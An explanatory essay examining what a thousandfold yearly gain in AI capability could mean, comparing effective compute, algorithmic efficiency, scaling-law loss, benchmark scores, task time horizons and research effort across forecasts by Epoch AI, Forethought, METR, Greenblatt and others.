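# Could AI capabilities grow 1,000-fold in a single year?

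## The claim, and the quantities it could refer to

AI systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, as developers have used more computing power and researchers have found ways to use it more efficiently. Some forecasters expect much faster improvement once AI systems can do the research themselves, and a thousandfold gain within a single year comes up in their forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that automated research could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year, and added that "that seems conservative". By his arithmetic, a decade of such progress is at least a hundred-thousandfold gain.

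Capability has no natural unit, and people who argue about a 1,000-fold increase often have different quantities in mind. Forecasters who arrive at that figure mostly mean effective compute.

### Effective compute

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Two developers can use the same training compute and end up with models of different quality because one has better methods. Effective compute accounts for both factors by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of current methods relative to those of a fixed reference year. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in the reference year. A year later it uses 400, and its methods get as much out of one unit as the old ones got out of three. Its effective compute is then 400 × 3 = 1,200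 units.

The factor of three in that example is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. If a given level takes 900 units of compute one year, 300 the next and 100 the year after, efficiency has tripled twice. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that efficiency does roughly triple each year. Performance in that estimate means accuracy at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

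Software progress is broader and includes every improvement that needs no additional chips, such as better training data and better ways of refining a model after its initial training. If new algorithms cut the compute requirement to a third, and better refinement adds another factor of three, software has improved ninefold on the same hardware. The yearly rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions changes some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, which is too much uncertainty to justify quoting effective compute to two significant figures.

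These factors multiply, so forecasters like to count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which can be added. A 4.5-fold increase is 0.65 orders of magnitude and a threefold increase is 0.48, so together they make 1.13, or a 13.5-fold increase. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that physical training compute has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3x a year, which gives "over 10x per year" for effective compute. Davidson and Houlden, also at Forethought, use a round 10x in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The 1,000x figure comes from three years of growth at 10x a year (10 × 10 × 10), so at that rate "1,000x in one year" means the same as "three years of progress in one year".

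How many years of ordinary progress a thousandfold gain represents depends on the annual growth rate used. At 13.5x a year, it is about 2.7 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that refinements after initial training add a further 3x a year. Including those raises the rate above 30x, and a thousandfold gain is then only about two years of progress. People who expect the same improvement in next year's models could therefore disagree about whether to call it "1,000x".

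The source of the gain also matters. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and additional compute have each supplied half of recent progress, counted in orders of magnitude. Their model then holds the chips fixed, so software alone has to advance by three orders of magnitude to deliver three years of total progress. At the recent rate, that is six years of software progress.

Full research automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, could make software move that fast. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Because a company could automate its research with a handful of digital workers or with a million, Davidson and Houlden specify 30 AI systems in place of each human researcher, each as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of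 900,000. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead counts AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without AI.

Automation might give progress only a one-time boost. A software intelligence explosion is the stronger possibility that progress keeps accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips, because better software makes better AI researchers, who then improve the software faster. If software efficiency doubles every four months, it grows 8x in a year. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it, there are almost five doublings in the year, or about 30x growth, and the next few doublings are faster still.

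### Other quantities that go by the name of capability

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. The number of copies a company can run is a separate quantity, which depends on how much each copy costs to run and how many chips are available to run them. To estimate how fast this number could grow, MacAskill and Moorhouse start with prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens; less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. They estimate that prices fall by around 10x a year, combine this with growth of about 2.5x a year in the chips available for running models, and conclude that the "AI population" could grow 25x a year at constant ability.

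Newer data suggest that the hardware part of this has sped up. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6x. Simply replacing 2.5 with 4.6 in the calculation would be wrong, because some of the fall in token prices presumably comes from the same faster hardware.

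MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doubling effective training compute "very roughly" halves the cost of running a model of given ability. By that rule, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would let developers run 1,000 times as many copies on the same budget. But they add in a footnote that if developers scale model size and training data together, halving the cost takes four times the effective compute. The number of copies would then grow by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. Nobody has settled which rule fits current models.

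MacAskill and Moorhouse define total AI research effort as the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems contribute, measured as the number of human researchers working remotely who would contribute as much. It therefore depends on both the number of systems and their ability. They imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. If that workforce grew 25x a year, it would overtake the world's ten million or so human researchers in about 17 months. They think 25x is too low, because companies can use their gains to make models smarter as well as to run more of them.

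Research speeds up less than proportionally as effort increases, partly because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this duplication by treating 100 times the effort in a year as about 30 times the speed. At that rate, a million times the effort would make research about 30,000 times faster, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to make research only ten times faster. Most of the difference comes from the limited number of chips on which AI researchers, like human ones, would have to test their ideas. So "a thousand times more AI research" might mean research that runs a hundred times faster or three times faster, depending on how much the limited supply of chips slows it down.

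Benchmark scores are on a different kind of scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at about 154. A 1,000-fold increase would mean a score of about 154,000, which no one is forecasting. The index is measured in points, somewhat like IQ, so faster progress means more points per year. The best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of that analysis as over the two years before.

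Task length does allow multiplication. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons have recently doubled about every three and a half months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven. That is roughly 10x a year, the same multiple as for effective compute, so the two are easy to confuse, but they need not grow together. A thousandfold rise in time horizon would take a model from eight-hour tasks to 8,000-hour tasks, or four years of full-time work. The definition of effective compute doesn't guarantee that a thousandfold increase in effective compute would produce that rise.

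The companies themselves have recently started using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure and published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used that record to calculate that loss on OpenAI's held-out code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean seven times the capability or seven times the effective compute.

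Loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The omission is large in an example from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

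Economic output is the furthest removed of these quantities. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that productivity across the economy currently grows 1.25% a year. In one of their scenarios, AI research effort rises ten-millionfold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than three hundred years' worth of technological development. Three hundred years of growth at 1.25% compounds to roughly a fortyfold rise in productivity. A fortyfold rise in ten years would be unprecedented, but it is far smaller than the ten-millionfold rise in research effort.

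### Twenty-five times a year, for a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse call that ten-millionfold scenario conservative. It does not support the thousandfold claim, because it covers the ten years after AI research effort has drawn level with human research effort. It assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting larger, that better software does not speed up further software progress, and that growth in efficiency and in chips for running models slows by about 30%. Their aggressive scenario assumes that training runs keep growing and that better software does speed up further progress.

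| Growth after parity with human researchers | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Compute for running models | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| AI research effort over the decade | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

Effective compute is the product of the top two rows. In the conservative scenario it grows 2.5x a year, so a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years. In the aggressive scenario it grows 10x a year, no faster than it has already been growing. The totals in the bottom row are enormous because they also factor in the chips that run the models and compound the growth over ten years.

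A dispute on an online forum shows how quickly this becomes confusing. A blogger defending the idea of an intelligence explosion wrote that the number of AI models the world can run is growing 25x a year, that the trends "show no signs of stopping", and that this growth would produce a 95-trillion-fold increase in a decade. The arithmetic is correct, since 25^10 is about 95 trillion. A commenter took the figure for a forecast made under a "conservative scenario" and asked why someone who believed it would bet only that US economic growth would reach 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. The blogger replied that the figure was only an example of rapid exponential growth. The commenter answered that if the blogger was not predicting the increase, then either the trends did show signs of stopping or the number of models was not growing 25x a year.

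The commenter had the wrong scenario, because 95 trillion matches the aggressive column and the conservative total is about ten million times smaller. But "no signs of stopping" does invite the commenter's reading. The blogger did not have to choose between the two options, since a growth rate can be real today and still not last ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to reach power and other limits after growing perhaps another 10,000-fold, probably well within the decade. The blogger's later essay, *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, takes growth of 3x a year as its low case, which compounds to nearly 60,000-fold over ten years, less than a billionth of the 95 trillion figure.

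The 25x-a-year figure can't be compared directly with 1,000x a year, because it is an estimate of how fast AI research effort already grows. About 10x of it comes from effective compute and 2.5x from additional chips. If effective compute grew 1,000x in a year, the same formula would give 2,500x growth in research effort, or about 80x with the square-root rule for running costs. The 25x also describes a trend that its proponents extend over several years, while the thousandfold claim needs only one exceptional year, so both could be true. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that their yearly rates are averages and that most of the growth in any one factor could fall within a short period. In a faster scenario they describe, algorithmic efficiency improves a billionfold in the decade after 2025. If it improved 1,000x in one of those years, the other nine would average less than 5x.

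### For which year, and on what condition

Even when the quantity is specified, "AI could improve a thousandfold in a year" can be read as any of three claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for another.

The boldest version of the claim is that capabilities will grow 1,000-fold in the coming year, with no conditions attached. This is less outlandish than it used to be. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically has, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. If each tenfold gain in effective compute represents the same amount of progress, twice the historical pace corresponds to 100x a year and three times to 1,000x. Suppose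 the pace stays at twice the historical rate until full automation arrives in July 2027. Capabilities would then grow tenfold in the first half of the year and would have to grow another hundredfold in the second half to reach 1,000x, which would require four times the historical pace as soon as automation arrived. If it arrived in October, the pace would have to be six times the historical rate.

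Most of the modelling concerns the conditional claim that once AI systems can do all of AI research, the following year brings a thousandfold gain. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of that at about 60%, counting only gains from software. Their figure does not include the chance that automation arrives by any particular date, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. Someone who thinks automation has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 would give about a 30% chance to a thousandfold gain that begins in 2027 and runs into 2028.

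In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is near, but as only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward, which Davidson said "still could go either way". Davidson also expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows. If capabilities were growing 10x a year before that speed-up, they would then grow between 100x and 1,000x a year, so the top of the range reaches 1,000-fold growth without an intelligence explosion.

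The weakest claim is that capabilities will grow a thousandfold in some future year. This requires enough room for improvement and one year in which progress covers three orders of magnitude. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, and they expect the ultimate limit on efficiency to be well beyond the brain's. If they are right, there is room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement from software alone. An uneventful 2027 would be strong evidence against the unconditional claim but very weak evidence against this one. It would not test the conditional claim at all unless full automation had arrived first.

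## What a thousandfold gain would change in practice

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has roughly estimated what a company would gain from more effective compute once research is fully automated and the gains come from better software. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would give the company about three times as many copies of its AI, make each copy think 1.25 times as fast, and improve the quality of each copy's work by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability.

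A standard deviation here measures how much people in the same profession differ in ability. In a profession of two million people whose ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. Someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

Greenblatt guesses that at full automation a company could run 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. Raw thinking speed contributes only a factor of five to that 50. Most of the rest comes from working around the clock, coordinating better and handing easy work to faster models.

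| | At full automation | After a further 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 540,000 |
| Speed relative to a human | 50x | about 98x |
| Copies times speed | 1 million | about 53 million |
| Quality in AI research | 0.5 standard deviations below the best human | about 3 above the best human |

Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's simpler rule, the same gain would allow 1,000 times as many AI copies, each as capable as before. The company in Greenblatt's scenario has only 27 times as many because it uses much of the gain to make each copy better.

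Three steps of quality add up to 3.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the median member of that two-million-person profession and the person ranked 320th. An AI that starts near the top would finish about 8 standard deviations above the median. Greenblatt puts the limits of human variation, short of aggressive genetic engineering, between 7 and 9 standard deviations. A thousandfold gain would therefore produce AI researchers about as good as a human could be, if a bell curve is still meaningful that far from the median.

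Greenblatt also tried a gentler scale, on which each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold. Three tenfold gains would take an AI from the level of the tenth-best researcher to that of the best researcher on 800 Earths. On the bell-curve scale, the same gains would take it to the level of the best researcher on something like a billion Earths. Greenblatt prefers the bell curve above the human range because in the board game Go, the best program developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

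### The evidence behind the conversion

The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes from a few comparisons. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with gains from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved in similar steps. In competitive programming, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1.

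Two looser analogies raise the estimate. People with 12% larger brains score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating that to a brain ten times as large gives a gain of 6 standard deviations. The training record of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

Some readers of the proposal suggested its estimate was too high, others that it was too low. One objected that the comparison of reasoning models counts only the compute used for reinforcement learning. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, total compute only doubled between o1-preview and o3, and the gain per tenfold increase was far more than one standard deviation. Greenblatt thought this made the estimate only slightly too low, because reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on programming contests.

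Another reader looked at a virology test with known scores for human experts. Leading models rose from the 43rd percentile of experts in 2023 to the 94th in April 2025, or about 0.9 standard deviations a year. If effective compute grew at least 10x a year over that period, three tenfold gains would add at most 2.7 standard deviations rather than 3.6.

Greenblatt had offered the 3x for copies and the 1.25x for speed as speculation, and a third reader asked what justified them. Greenblatt was later sympathetic to a lower estimate of the quality gain and said that the gain per tenfold increase is probably much smaller at current capability levels. The conversion is therefore a poor guide to a thousandfold gain that comes before full automation.

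### Half the reducible error

Researchers have measured the effect of compute on prediction error much more carefully. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, is the loss.

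*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses a common formula for how loss falls with training compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^α

C is the compute and E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible part, where A is a constant and the negative exponent α determines how quickly that part shrinks.

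*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that reducible loss scales with compute to the power of about −0.1. Since 1,000^−0.1 is 0.50, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,000. An earlier study led by Jared Kaplan found an exponent half as large, which would mean a thousandfold increase removes about 29% of the reducible loss. By definition, a thousandfold gain in effective compute has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute, even if part of the gain comes from better algorithms.

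These numbers come from small experiments. The 2024 paper checked its curve with one larger run of about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/250,000 of common estimates for GPT-4's training compute.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) divides the reducible loss into a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer who scaled both equally would use 1,000 times the compute to train a model about 32 times as large on about 32 times as much text.

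How far total loss would fall depends on the irreducible part, which nobody knows. OpenAI's recent models have reached a loss of about 0.76 on the company's test data, according to Pachocki. Suppose the exponent of −0.1 applies there too. A thousandfold gain would then bring the total down to 0.63 if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but only to 0.73 if it is 0.70.

### Small on one scale, enormous on another

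Pachocki gives GPT-3.5 a loss of 0.99, which means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is about 47%. Pachocki associates that ten-percentage-point difference with the change from fluent conversation to solving mathematical problems that researchers had worked on for years. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI has since changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that.

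Small improvements in accuracy matter more in long tasks. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

Time horizons, METR's measure of task length, behave much like this. *METR Time Horizons* reports recent growth of about 10x a year, which would multiply them by 1,000 in three years. An essay on an online forum pointed out that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's test tasks, so a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, corresponds to about 60% more. Epoch AI measures recent growth of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so three years at that rate would add 42 points to a score of around 160.

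Neither scale can measure how many times more capable a model has become. Saying that something is 1,000 times as hot makes sense only on a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, and the index has no such zero. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because it changed the scale.

Time horizon has a true zero, but treating it as a measure of capability gives strange results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had a horizon of 719 minutes and scored 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

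Whether progress seems to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, and one showed none. That measure came from a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

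### Model generations as a yardstick

By Davidson and Houlden's reckoning, a thousandfold gain in one year would be as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, or from GPT-3.5 to o3. Those steps each took about three years.

GPT-2, released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation on almost anything. By the time of o3, OpenAI had a model that beat people with PhDs on difficult science questions in their own fields. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on those questions. Epoch AI puts a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 113 points and o3 at 147.

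The step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT may be too large an example of a thousandfold gain. By one estimate, GPT-4 had about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. If Greenblatt is right that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at launch, was 10 to 30 times behind GPT-4, then it had about 10,000 to 30,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2.

The step to o3 raises a different problem, because much of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it is unclear how much effective compute they count for. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

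Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162, which raised the best score by 15 points in the 14 months since o3. A thousandfold gain, taken as three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, would add 42 points, nearly three times as much. The type of achievement has also changed. o3 impressed people by answering hard questions with known answers, whereas the models Pachocki describes solve problems that no one had solved before.

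The effects of another step of that size are hard to predict. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, including some that nobody can yet test. Human exams could measure most of the improvement after GPT-3.5 because that model was well below expert level. They would measure very little of a thousandfold gain after full automation, which would begin with systems that already match the best AI researchers.

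### Effective compute and usefulness

A thousandfold gain in effective compute would not necessarily make AI a thousand times as reliable or useful. If a model's mistakes at work fell in proportion to its reducible loss, the scaling law above implies that the gain would halve them, for example from one step in 100 to one in 200. The AI could then complete tasks about twice as long. Mistakes may well fall faster, since reinforcement learning can remove them without changing pretraining loss. But a business that can tolerate only one failure in 10,000 might still find the improved system too unreliable to use.

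Economic value has not followed the capability measures closely either. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and early 2026. In METR's studies of working software developers, AI tools went from slowing developers down by about 20% to speeding them up by about 20%, though the second figure has many caveats. Conversely, coding agents changed the daily work of many programmers without any visible jump in the time-horizon trend, perhaps because the models had been good enough for some time before companies built products around them.

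In science, the benefit depends on how much exceptional ability matters in a field. Greenblatt thinks it matters a lot in AI research, where the best scientists get far more out of the same computing power than typical ones do. In some other fields, Greenblatt expects that an AI far beyond the best human would achieve little more than that human. Greenblatt gives only about a 50% chance that even a millionfold gain would lead, within a year, to technological progress as transformative as building products atom by atom.

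Many scientific projects also have to wait for physical processes. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, doing the thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

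## How much compute and better algorithms add in an ordinary year

The speed-up needed for a thousandfold year depends on how fast AI improved before AI systems contributed much to research. The usual figure for growth in effective compute, 10x a year, is the rounded product of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can measure the first fairly well but the second only poorly.

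### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, defined as those among the five largest at release, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same rate and calculates that it would allow training runs with about 3,000 times today's compute by 2030. At 5x a year, compute alone takes more than four years to provide a thousandfold gain.

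Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5x a year, and each year a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, so compute grows about 5.2x a year. Part of the extra spending has gone on longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. Growth from longer runs may end after 2027, because a very long run is eventually outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and methods.

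The rate for the last two years is less certain because the leading companies now publish little about their training runs. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, uses a growth rate of 4x a year and notes that growth in pretraining compute has slowed somewhat. OpenAI's total computing power, including the chips that serve its users, roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

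### Estimating efficiency from models of different dates

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually pick a level of performance and list the models that reached it, in order of release. They keep each model that used less training compute than any before it and fit a line through those points. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

A related method compares two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came out five years after GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute such a rise in score previously required, and derived an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

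These trend lines are often fitted to only a few data points, and extrapolating them can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244-million-fold.

Statistical models use more of the data by fitting one equation to compute, performance and release date together, but they need stronger assumptions. One such model relies on the assumption that every developer has equally good software on any given date. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

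The often-quoted estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study of pretraining led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With newer data, its 95% range is 1.5x to 64x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, estimated 6x with its main method and 10x by looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a separate line for each capability level and took a weighted average of the slopes.

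The rate of "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Distillation lets developers reach old levels of performance with much less compute, but it doesn't help anyone reach a new one.

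Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates, in which the compute requirement halves every eight, six and seven and a half months, a reduction of roughly 3x or 4x a year. Two are for the compute needed to train a model. The third is for the compute needed to run one, and the essay attributes that reduction mostly to distillation.

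The newest estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms is lower than most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four sources and arrives at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5x, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. The main source tracks how much computation open models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It gives 3.2x by itself, but three estimates based on training lower the pooled figure. Tadepalli used the figure in a model of whether AI research can speed itself up, and it contributed more to the uncertainty in the result than the other five inputs combined.

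Ho's own best guess in early 2026 was far higher, at 10x a year with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, although Ho said it could change from day to day. Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Ho's 10x covers post-training as well as pretraining, while Tadepalli's main source measures only the cost of running models on a fixed task. For pretraining alone, about 3x is still reasonable, but nobody could rule out 2x or 6x.

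### Data explained more of the gain than architecture

In the estimates above, "algorithmic efficiency" covers all gains that extra compute does not explain, including those from better training data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data accounts for a large fraction of the total, since few changes to the algorithms themselves have had a massive impact in recent years.

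For the 2026 paper *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, took one published model recipe (an architecture together with its training settings) and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models from scratch using combinations of the two, including all 49 pairings at one compute budget, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

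The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest data set contained about nine billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest contained text that a trained classifier had picked from scrapes of the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51x a year. Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24x a year.

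Changing both together saved about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year. Multiplying the two savings measured separately would give 44x, which overstates the total about threefold.

The experiment was also tiny, with its largest runs using 10^19 operations, about a fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Patel and Han think clean data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb messy text. They also argue that better training recipes mattered mainly because they made enormous runs possible, by preventing instabilities and memory problems that don't occur in small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise finds that the most important changes to algorithms save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

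The result also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a data set that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based one, probably because knowing about patents doesn't help answer the test's ten sets of everyday English questions. For these reasons, 1.57x is better read as a low estimate for one part of software progress than as a correction to the usual 3x.

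The result still affects how long the ordinary rate can last. Most of the data sets were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and filtering can only improve a fixed stock of text so much. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) attributes the data gains to better filtering and better synthetic data, both of which machine-learning researchers can produce without outside experts. The experiment supports the claim about filtering but did not examine synthetic data.

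### The extra 3x for post-training

The blogger whose 25x figure started the forum dispute also gives a much higher rate for effective compute, 45x a year, which is the product of 5x for training compute, 3x for algorithmic efficiency and 3x for post-training.

Post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, includes rewarding a model for correct solutions and connecting it to a calculator or the internet. These steps improve models, so an estimate that leaves them out is too low. But the 3x figure is Anthropic's informal estimate, and the company's safety policy gives no reasoning for it.

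Multiplying an estimate by a further 3x for post-training counts post-training twice if the estimate already includes it. Estimates based on comparing finished models do include it, because the comparison captures the gains from pretraining and post-training together. Ho's 2024 estimate of 3x covers only pretraining, so multiplying it by a post-training factor is legitimate. The 6x from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already includes some post-training, and Ho's 10x is meant to include all of it.

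The extra factor could also count some compute twice. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half, according to 80,000 Hours. If the 5x counts all training compute, it already includes the benefit of using more compute for reinforcement learning, so the extra factor should include only improvements in how well developers use that compute.

Most direct evidence on post-training comes from individual jumps in efficiency. The first reasoning models, for example, gave a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. One jump on tests that suit the method doesn't establish a yearly rate, and developers have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate one reliably.

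Other people who try to count every source of progress get totals similar to the blogger's. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster who signs as Eli estimates software progress at about 6.3x a year and compute growth at 4.5x, which multiply to 28x. Multiplying Ho's 10x by 5x for compute gives 50x. So 45x is a defensible guess at total progress, although there is almost no evidence for one of its three factors.

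### The pace that 1,000x requires

If effective compute normally grows by a factor of G each year, a thousandfold gain takes log(1,000) / log(G) ordinary years. Achieving it in one year requires progress at that many times the normal pace. If G is 45, for example, progress would have to be 1.8 times as fast as normal.

Automated researchers would mainly speed up software progress. If compute grows at its usual rate during the year, software has to supply the rest of the 1,000-fold growth, so software progress must speed up by a larger factor than overall progress.

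| Ordinary yearly growth | Compute × software | Overall pace needed | Software speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2 × 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 12x | 4 × 3 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 12.5x | 5 × 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 15x | 5 × 3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 28x | 4.5 × 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 45x | 5 × 3 × 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 50x | 5 × 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

In the 15x row, for example, compute contributes 5x, so software has to improve 200-fold to reach 1,000x. At 3x a year, that would normally take 4.8 years, the figure in the last column.

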